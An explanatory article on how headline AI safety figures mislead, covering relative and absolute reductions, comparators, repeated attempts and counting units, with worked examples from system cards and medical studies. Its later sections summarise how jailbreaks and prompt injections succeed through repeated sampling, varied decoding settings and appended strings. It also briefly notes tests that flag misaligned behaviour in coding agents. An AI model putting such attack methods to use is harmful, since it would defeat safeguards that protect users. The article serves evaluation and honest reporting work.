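# How headline safety improvement numbers can mislead and how to report them honestly

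## What a safety improvement number is made of

AI developers and researchers test how often a model does something they do not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon or obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. After changing the model to make such behaviour rarer, they usually repeat the test and sum up the change in one figure, like "65% fewer undesired responses" or "attack success cut to 2%". These figures appear in research papers, product announcements and system cards, which are developers' technical reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests.

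In an invented example, a research team reports the headline result "Our method cuts harmful responses by 80%." The team has a chat model that sometimes helps with requests it should decline. They train the model further on examples of good refusals, then send the same 500 harmful requests to the old and new versions. The old version gives 60 harmful responses (12%) and the new version gives 12 (2.4%). That is 48 fewer harmful responses, or 80% of the original 60.

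The extra training is the intervention, meaning the change that someone claims had an effect. Other possible interventions include a filter that screens requests, a new system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), and an update to the whole model.

### The steps behind the 80%

The team first had to choose its requests. Five hundred blunt questions about explosives make a very different test from five hundred requests spread over fraud, self-harm and extremism. Real developers also choose differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI built the main test set for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from difficult conversations in real use, focusing on cases that existing models were not yet handling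 well.

Testing a model only on harmful requests doesn't show whether it has started refusing ordinary questions. Many teams therefore add a benign test set of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" They use it to measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or fails to answer. If that happens with 6 of 200 requests, the rate is 3%. Anthropic reports 0.34% for Fable 5.1 in its consumer app, claude.ai. The fictional headline doesn't include an over-refusal rate.

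The next choice is how many attempts each request gets. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. The fictional team made each request only once. Anthropic reports results for different numbers of attempts on a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that an AI agent reads during a task. An attacker's chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

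The team then runs both versions. It has to decide whether to test the model on its own, with a product's system prompt, or with filters as well. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the harmful requests with and without a system prompt, both times leaving off the additional safeguards it applies in production. The share of responses that did not facilitate the harm was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai. The same underlying model therefore gave harmful responses 5.33% of the time without the system prompt and 0.47% of the time with it.

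The fictional run produces 1,000 responses, 500 from each version, for a judge to label. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that labels a response as harmful, safe, compliant or better. To test political even-handedness, for example, Anthropic used a Claude model to judge Claude Opus 5's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides. A judge usually works from a rubric, the written criteria for scoring a response. A one-line rubric might read: "Label the response harmful if it contains any step that the requester could carry out." The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide written by government institutes, defines a rubric more fully as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The guide mostly concerns tests of what models can do and leaves attacks on safeguards aside,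 but the vocabulary is the same.

Evaluators have to decide how strict the rubric should be. In one of Anthropic's test conversations, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described how to make an injection safer. Some people would call that sensible harm reduction. Anthropic grades this test conservatively to catch more kinds of failure, and it flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when the model discouraged drug use.

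Once the labels exist, the team aggregates them, that is, turns them into a rate. The usual one is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the system produced the unwanted response, under a stated number of attempts. In the fictional test, with one attempt per request:

- old version: 60 / 500 = 12%
- new version: 12 / 500 = 2.4%

When an attacker makes more than one attempt per scenario, the success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In a test of prompt injection against coding agents, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, without the filters that Anthropic adds to catch injections, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (77.5%). Anthropic reports both figures from this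 run.

To measure an improvement, the team needs more than a single rate. It also needs a comparator, the model or system against which it measures the intervention. Here the comparator is the same model before the extra training, but it could have been a rival's model, last year's release, or the old model with a one-sentence safety instruction added. In practice the team chooses the comparator before running anything, because the comparator has to go through the same test. OpenAI cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with those in the Astra card, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

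Last, the team has to express the difference, and it picked the relative reduction, the fall in the rate divided by the starting rate:

(12% − 2.4%) / 12% = 80%

It could have given the absolute reduction (the starting rate minus the final rate), which is 9.6 percentage points. It could also have written that harmless responses rose from 88% to 97.6%. All three correctly describe the same 1,000 labels.

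### Describing, inferring and calling a system safer

If the team counted correctly and the judge labelled every response as a careful expert would, the 80% is true. Whether the headline is true depends on what it means. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims about attack success rates, and the same distinction helps here.

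A descriptive claim covers only the tested cases, so it follows directly from the counts. For example, on these 500 requests, with one attempt each, this judge labelled 60 of the old version's responses and 12 of the new version's as harmful.

An inferential claim extends the result from tested cases to untested ones. Most readers will take "our method cuts harmful responses" in this sense, because they want to know what the model will do with the next request. The team is then trying to learn an estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, as distinct from the number it obtains. One possible estimand is the probability that the new version, asked once, gives a harmful response to a harmful request from one of its actual users. The 2.4% is an estimate of that probability, and its accuracy depends on how closely the 500 test requests resemble what those users send. If the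 team wrote all its requests in English and half the users write in Hindi, the claim about users may be false even though the count is correct.

The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for tests of ability. *New Report*, its February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different uncertainty calculations because a test contains only a sample of the similar questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A test can therefore provide good evidence that model A beat model B on its questions without settling whether A is better at similar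 questions.

OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and it warns that error rates on them are not representative of average production traffic. Someone who quoted one of those rates as the frequency of unsafe responses in daily use would be making a false claim, even though the rate itself is accurate.

An evaluative claim adds a judgement of worth, such as that the new version is safer or the method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Even if the difference holds for all such patients, and not only for those in the trial, calling the new treatment superior assumes that three-year survival is the right measure of superiority. A doctor might also ask about side effects, and a health service about cost.

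"Safer" needs the same treatment, because people use the word for many different things they test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Even benchmarks assigned the same safety concept often produced rankings that correlated only weakly, so a model near the top of one ranking may be well down another. The fictional team can defend "gives fewer harmful responses to direct requests of these kinds" far more easily than "safer".

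Real announcements often make these claims without separating them. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the support is a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The ratio of flags is descriptive. The expectation that Astra will misbehave about half as often when customers use it would be inferential, and "better aligned" is evaluative. OpenAI also supports the evaluative claim with a new suite of alignment tests, and it concedes in the full card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

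### Who relies on these numbers

Researchers read such figures in papers to decide which method to adopt or build on, so they need a fair comparison of methods more than the exact rate in any one product. System cards have a wider readership, including outsiders who check the reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are. It does not test the models.

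Buyers are in a harder position, since they have to apply the result to their own staff and customers. When NIST asked for comments on its draft testing guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it named business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. A bank that wants a chat assistant needs to know what will happen when its own customers use it, with the bank's system prompt and staff checking the answers, so the descriptive claim about 500 requests is of little use to it.

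That goes well beyond what the test measured. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists the inferences people make to get from a test result to such a conclusion. They assume that the result holds for further cases, that it reflects an underlying capability, and that this capability will show up in new tasks. They also apply the result to a different system or workplace, and make assumptions about how well people will check the output and what will follow from its use. Each inference needs its own evidence. In Reynolds's example from legal research, a benchmark result and a study of a deployed system can both be sound without any evidence connecting them.

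Governments also read these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers must piece together a full picture of what AI systems can do from a patchwork of benchmarks and other sources. Some of the tests now matter legally too. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A developer who submitted the fictional 80% under that chapter would have to give the regulator evidence that the fall extends beyond the 500 requests.

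## Relative reductions, starting rates and the choice of comparator

The fictional team could have reported its result as an 80% fall or as a fall of 9.6 percentage points. Medical researchers use the same two measures when a drug makes a bad outcome rarer, and they add a third, the number needed to treat. If p₀ is the rate under the comparator and p₁ the rate under the intervention, then:

- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
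- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

The number needed to treat is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid the bad outcome. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, which summarises a 2011 review of medical experiments, illustrates the measures with an osteoporosis drug. Over three years, 10% of untreated people broke a hip, compared with 5% of people who took the drug. The relative reduction is 50%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, and 20 people must take the drug for one to avoid a fracture. For a chat model, the same measure counts requests instead of patients, and the fictional team's training prevents one harmful response for roughly every ten harmful requests (1 / 0.096 = 10.4).

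Dividing by the starting rate removes it from the result, so one relative figure fits very different changes:

| | Start | End | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Requests per harmful response avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with frequent failures | 50% | 10% | 80% | 40 points | 2.5 |
| System with rare failures | 0.05% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.04 points | 2,500 |

"80% fewer harmful responses" is correct for both systems, but the one with rare failures was safer before its improvement than the other is now. A small absolute reduction can still matter if enough people use the product. Across a billion harmful requests, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points prevents 400,000 harmful responses. In medicine, as *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* points out, a treatment that halves the risk of death could save 50, 25 or 5 lives in every 1,000, depending on whether the starting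 risk is 10%, 5% or 1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to increases in risk. 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

The wording is even more ambiguous when a developer counts good responses and says they "improved by 50%". If a model used to respond safely 40% of the time, this could mean that it now does so 90% of the time (a gain of 50 percentage points), 60% (a 50% relative increase in safe responses) or 70% (a 50% relative decrease in unsafe ones). If the model had started at 90%, only the last reading would be possible, because the other two would put the rate above 100%.

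### How readers respond to each format

Experiments in medicine suggest that readers mostly don't convert one measure into another in their heads, so the choice of measure matters. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor was offering them statins, at one pill a day and $50 a month. The pills always cut a 6% ten-year risk of heart disease by 30%, to 4.2%. Each person saw this effect in one of six formats, chosen at random. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% decided to take the pills, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats, such as the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. The gap remained whatever weight people had earlier given to heart disease, the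 cost and the daily pill.

The review that Cochrane summarises combined 35 such studies. Readers perceived relative reductions as 0.41 standard deviations larger than absolute ones and found them 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive, but understood the two almost equally well. The choice of format influenced health professionals as much as the public. None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do, so the effect on real decisions is less certain.

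Fahey and colleagues found a similar pattern in funding decisions. Health authority members were more willing to fund a programme when its results were presented as relative reductions, and the effect was stronger for mammography, where the outcome was rarer. This is a problem for AI safety, because developers often report on failures that are very rare in ordinary use.

Adding the starting rate may not fix this. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, offered 1,519 Danes a hypothetical drug that would cut their risk of a heart attack by between 10% and 60%. About 49% accepted it at 10% and 58–60% at every higher value, so a drug could be three times as effective as another and attract hardly any more takers. Half the participants also learned that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.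 This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the others had heard that their risk was "slightly increased" and guessed at a similar figure. An author who wants readers to know the absolute reduction should therefore calculate it for them. The number needed to treat is a poor substitute. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, found that it reduced patients' understanding, and that absolute reductions gave them a more accurate picture than relative ones.

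Relative figures may carry over better than absolute ones from one population to another. Suppose a filter stops four in five harmful responses wherever it runs. A bank whose assistant fails on 1% of harmful requests can expect that rate to fall to 0.2%, and a games company that starts at 10% can expect 2%. Neither company could predict much from the absolute reduction in the developer's own test.

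Medicine offers some support for this. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) examined 64,929 meta-analyses, each of which pools studies of one medical question. In about 40% of them, results were less consistent across studies on the absolute scale than on the relative one, while the reverse was true in only 10–15%. They caution that their measures of consistency are uncertain, especially with few studies or rare events. A filter may not behave like a drug, so a developer should test whether the ratio holds in new settings before anyone relies on it.

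It is sensible to ask for both the relative and the absolute reduction. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013) advises researchers to apply the relative effect to the starting risk of each recognisable group of patients and to publish the resulting absolute differences alongside it. It cites an analysis of leading general medical journals in which 68% of the studies left absolute risks out of the abstract, and about half of those didn't report them anywhere else in the paper.

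They also warn of "mismatched framing", in which an author reports benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. An AI developer could do this by announcing "80% fewer harmful responses, with over-refusal up by only two points". If that rise were from 1% to 3%, over-refusal would have tripled.

### OpenAI's 65–80%

On October 27, 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, for conversations with people in distress. The headline of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) was a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Further down come three results for each topic:

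| Topic | Estimated fall in production traffic | Fall found by clinicians | Compliance in automated test | Fall in failures in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The last column shows the relative reduction in failures, calculated from the compliance scores. For mental health, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of (73 − 8) / 73 = 89%.

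The headline uses the production estimates. For mental health, the same update cut undesired responses by 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the column, partly because the comparators differ. According to a footnote, the production changes are relative to the August 15 version of GPT-5, which is also the comparator in the automated tests. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

The conversations differ too. The production estimates come from real use, whereas each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw out bad responses. The clinicians judged a smaller set of responses to challenging conversations.

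The graders also differ. Psychiatrists and psychologists used their professional judgment, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In the automated tests, software scored responses against OpenAI's taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad behaviour that the company also used to teach the model. The intervention varies slightly too, because OpenAI attributes the production result for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model".

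The difference in comparator probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the clinicians' results and the production estimates. On mental health, the new model failed 35% as often as the August GPT-5 in the production estimates and 61% as often as GPT-4o in the clinicians' grading. If the cases and graders had been equivalent, GPT-4o would have failed only 57% as often as the August GPT-5 (0.35 / 0.61). The same calculation gives 34% for emotional reliance. The August GPT-5 would then have been much worse than GPT-4o in both areas.

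There is some evidence of a smaller step backwards from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that campaigners sent 120 prompts to both models and counted 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, so GPT-4o failed 83% as often. With so few prompts, chance could account for some of that gap. If the result holds more widely, part of October's improvement reversed an earlier decline, and a comparison with August alone would hide this.

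The production and clinician figures also lack starting rates, so readers cannot turn them into absolute reductions. What OpenAI does publish is the estimated prevalence of the conversations:

| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

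These rows overlap because one person can show several signs. They measure how often the situation arises, not how often the model's response falls short. In a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A 65% reduction would take the number of failures from 100 to 35 if the August model fell short on 20% of those messages, but from 10 to 3.5 if it fell short on 2%.

OpenAI acknowledged much of this. It wrote that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that its prevalence estimates might change materially. A footnote compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also included its usual warnings about unrepresentative error rates on hard tests and about comparing scores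 over time.

The last warning soon proved apt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out with the announcement, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) followed 16 days later. Both compare the August and October versions of GPT-5 on tests with the same names. The scores are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies:

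| Test | Published | August version | October version | Gain | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | October 27 | 50.7% | 97.6% | 46.9 points | 95% |
| Emotional reliance | November 12 | 68.8% | 98.6% | 29.8 points | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | October 27 | 87.4% | 93.3% | 5.9 points | 47% |
| Self-harm, intent | November 12 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0 points | 0% |

For emotional reliance, the August version's failure rate dropped from about 49% to 31% between the two publications, and the absolute gain shrank by more than a third. The relative reduction barely changed, as defenders of relative figures would hope. For self-harm, changes of a few percentage points cut the relative reduction from 47% to zero. When failures are already uncommon, the divisor is small, so a relative figure can change a lot on little evidence.

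### Gains with no starting rate

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to take more account of warning signs earlier in a conversation and adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts over from previous conversations. In long single conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

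OpenAI gives no rate before or after the change for any of the four figures, and doesn't specify what kind of percentage they are. If the 50% is a relative gain in safe responses, the old rate of safe responses was at most 67%, because one and a half times anything higher would exceed 100%. If it is a gain in percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. If it is a relative fall in unsafe responses, the old rate could have been almost anything. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% safe would halve unsafe responses, from 2% to 1%. OpenAI describes the model as "substantially more likely" to recognise the danger and respond appropriately, which suggests a relative gain in successes but doesn't establish one.

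OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published nine days earlier, gives a different comparison instead of the missing rates. On the standard self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 87.8% and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 88.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two documents need not conflict, because the card compares successive models without system-level safeguards, whereas the May 14 figures concern updates for conversations in which danger emerges gradually.

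The omission is a pity, because the evaluation was better than the percentages alone suggest. OpenAI also tested whether the safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse. Responses remained broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between versions with and without the summaries. Developers can also estimate a rate close to everyday use. For its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI took deidentified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically.

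### Choosing the comparator

Even when both rates are public, a model can look better or worse depending on the comparator. In the November 2025 addendum, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test. The August GPT-5 had scored 25.1%, so the failure rate fell by 84% relative to that version. The October version had scored 94.4%, so relative to that one the failure rate more than doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. OpenAI reported both comparisons and called the second a slight regression. It added that early measurements in live use showed a slight improvement over the October version, with low statistical confidence.

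Someone deciding whether to accept an update needs a comparison with the model they use now. A comparison with an older model is useful to people who still rely on that model, but the reported improvement also includes gains from the releases in between. The comparator can also change while its name stays the same. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI notes that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

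Researchers who propose a defence often compare it with an undefended model, which can overstate how much it would help in a real product. The claude.ai system prompt alone cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%. If a new filter brought the rate down to 0.3%, its developers could claim a 94% reduction from the undefended model, but a company already using the system prompt would see a reduction of only 36%.

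An undefended model is still the right comparator for measuring how much the safeguards reduce risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that traditional risk management distinguishes inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards, because a model that gives few dangerous answers may be refusing to give them or may not know them.

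In the accompanying article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on four models then in use. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they first measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the others with fewer than 15%. On compliance alone, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe, but an attacker who got past the refusals could learn much more from o1.

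Developers also compare their models with competitors', usually when assessing marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

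Anthropic and OpenAI justify this by arguing that strict safeguards on one model do little for overall safety when an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That is plausible for an attacker who can switch products. It is less convincing for accidents such as harmful mental health advice, because Williams and colleagues point out that these are likely to increase as more people use poorly protected models. They also doubt that a developer can reliably judge how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work.

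A baseline that includes existing AI also rises as models become more dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a post-AI baseline and contrasts it with a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. If a developer accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available, seven successive models could each pass and together nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ = 1.95). A comparison with the pre-AI baseline would make that increase clear.

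The paper found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommends that they do. They also need to define "existing AI". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a developer could include its own earlier models in the baseline or only those of its competitors. If it includes its own, each model it releases raises the baseline risk against which it judges the next.

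## What is being counted: requests, attempts and exclusions

Every absolute or relative reduction compares two rates, and each rate's denominator is the number of cases in which a failure could have occurred. The fictional team divided its new version's 12 harmful responses by 500 requests to get 2.4%, but it could have used a different denominator.

Suppose the 500 requests had come from ten testers posing as users, each holding ten conversations of five requests. Together, the testers pursue 20 attack goals, which are things an attacker wants to obtain, such as a working phishing email. Each goal gets five conversations. The judge again labels 12 responses as harmful. These occur in 8 conversations, which involve 6 testers and 5 goals.

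| Unit | With a harmful response | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 12 | 500 | 2.4% |
| Conversation | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| Attack goal | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| User | 6 | 10 | 60% |

Requests and responses would also have different rates if the testers had sent each request several times.

A company that wants to know how many harmful responses its product gives in a day needs the rate per response. Conversations are a better unit when one bad reply can undo several good ones, as when a suicidal person is talking to a chatbot. In Anthropic's longer tests, a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm but passed 60% of the conversations. The two tests use different material, so the unit may explain only part of that gap.

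The rate per user shows how many people a problem reaches. It rises over longer periods because people who keep using a product have more chances to run into a failure. Goals are the natural unit for a determined attacker, who needs only one success. Most research on attacks counts goals, which Chouldechova and colleagues point out makes "attack success rate" a misleading name. The figure is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, so researchers can raise it by making more attempts at each goal.

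### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and therefore:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 this gives:

- 1 attempt: 1%
- 90 attempts: 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%
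- 392 attempts: 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The model is exactly as likely to fail on any one attempt in all three cases.

The formula applies to a single request. The result across a whole test set depends on how the failures are spread among requests. For example, two defences could each let through 1% of single attempts. Out of 100 requests, Defence A always stops the same 99 and always fails on the other one. Defence B stops each request on 99% of attempts.

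| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed against A | Requests that succeed against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 1% | 60% |
| 392 | 1% | 98% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish them. B looks strong in that test but is nearly useless against someone who can keep trying.

Real systems tend to fall in between. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against the November 2025 model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack successfully than others.

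It is therefore a mistake to calculate the risk from many attempts by putting an average rate into the formula. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports two tests with 200 attempts per scenario. The share of successful attempts was almost the same in both, 0.56% for coding and 0.54% for computer use (operating a screen with mouse and keyboard). The formula would predict at least one success in about two thirds of the scenarios in each test. But the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and in only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successful attempts in that test.

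The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a detector for injected instructions to the older Opus 4.8, running with extended thinking, the share of computer-use attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 7 to 8 out of 14. One extra scenario could easily be chance, but a developer who published only the first result would report an improvement that the second doesn't support.

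An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how a system can drift from A towards B. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta, and collected 49 responses to each request under each of many settings, including different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 climbed as the temperature rose. While many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, more of those that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally, often at least once in 49 attempts.

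Attempts are often not independent either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, notes that success rates rise differently with the number of attempts for near-identical prompts, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The survey treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as different quantities to estimate. It recommends that testers fix the numbers of attempts in advance and report the whole series of results, which prevents them from selecting a flattering result afterwards.

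*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of harmful requests, such as 90%. For defence B, that is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 230 attempts. For defence A, no number of attempts would reach 90%. The paper's method predicts the figure from a smaller test, which takes much less computing but makes the result depend on the fitted curve.

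Testing with one attempt is right for estimating what happens when ordinary users ask something once, or when the company would close an attacker's account after the first try. If an attacker can easily try again, the test should allow many attempts. For example, someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts if an AI agent reads each one. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection each time they try.

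### Comparing unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) must be worth comparing. They call this conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would fail the first condition. They found comparisons of this kind in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

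Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method. Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. For each request, they generated 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, then used a scoring model to select the most promising one for the judge. For the established method, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, they generated only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this search had produced 500 strings, so a fairer test could have tried 392 of them, though the new method might still have won.

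The other case study by Chouldechova and colleagues concerns the baseline. Chu and colleagues (2024) gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating the unmodified requests could have matched or beaten most of the jailbreak methods.

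The same mismatch can make a defence look better than it is. If a developer tests an undefended model with 90 attempts per request and the defended model with one, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success on any request against either model, the measured attack success rate falls from 60% to 1%, a 98% relative reduction, even though the defence does nothing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts, and recommends matching the number of responses for this reason.

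Papers may use the same name for measures that count differently. Suppose researchers try ten prompt templates on 100 requests, and each template works on a different ten requests. The success rate is 100% if a request counts as a success when any template works on it, but 10% if the researchers report only the single best template. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations labelled "Top-1".

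### Which requests enter the test

A compliance rate measures harmful behaviour only if answering the requests is harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests, and in some categories with 80% or more. These rates are less alarming than they appear because some of the requests are not dangerous. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work.

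Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Many of the requests begin with "Can you", so a model could answer by saying what it is able to do without doing it. One of the two clearly allowed requests asks for help producing social media posts for a campaign, and Meta's Llama 3 responded by asking for more details. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

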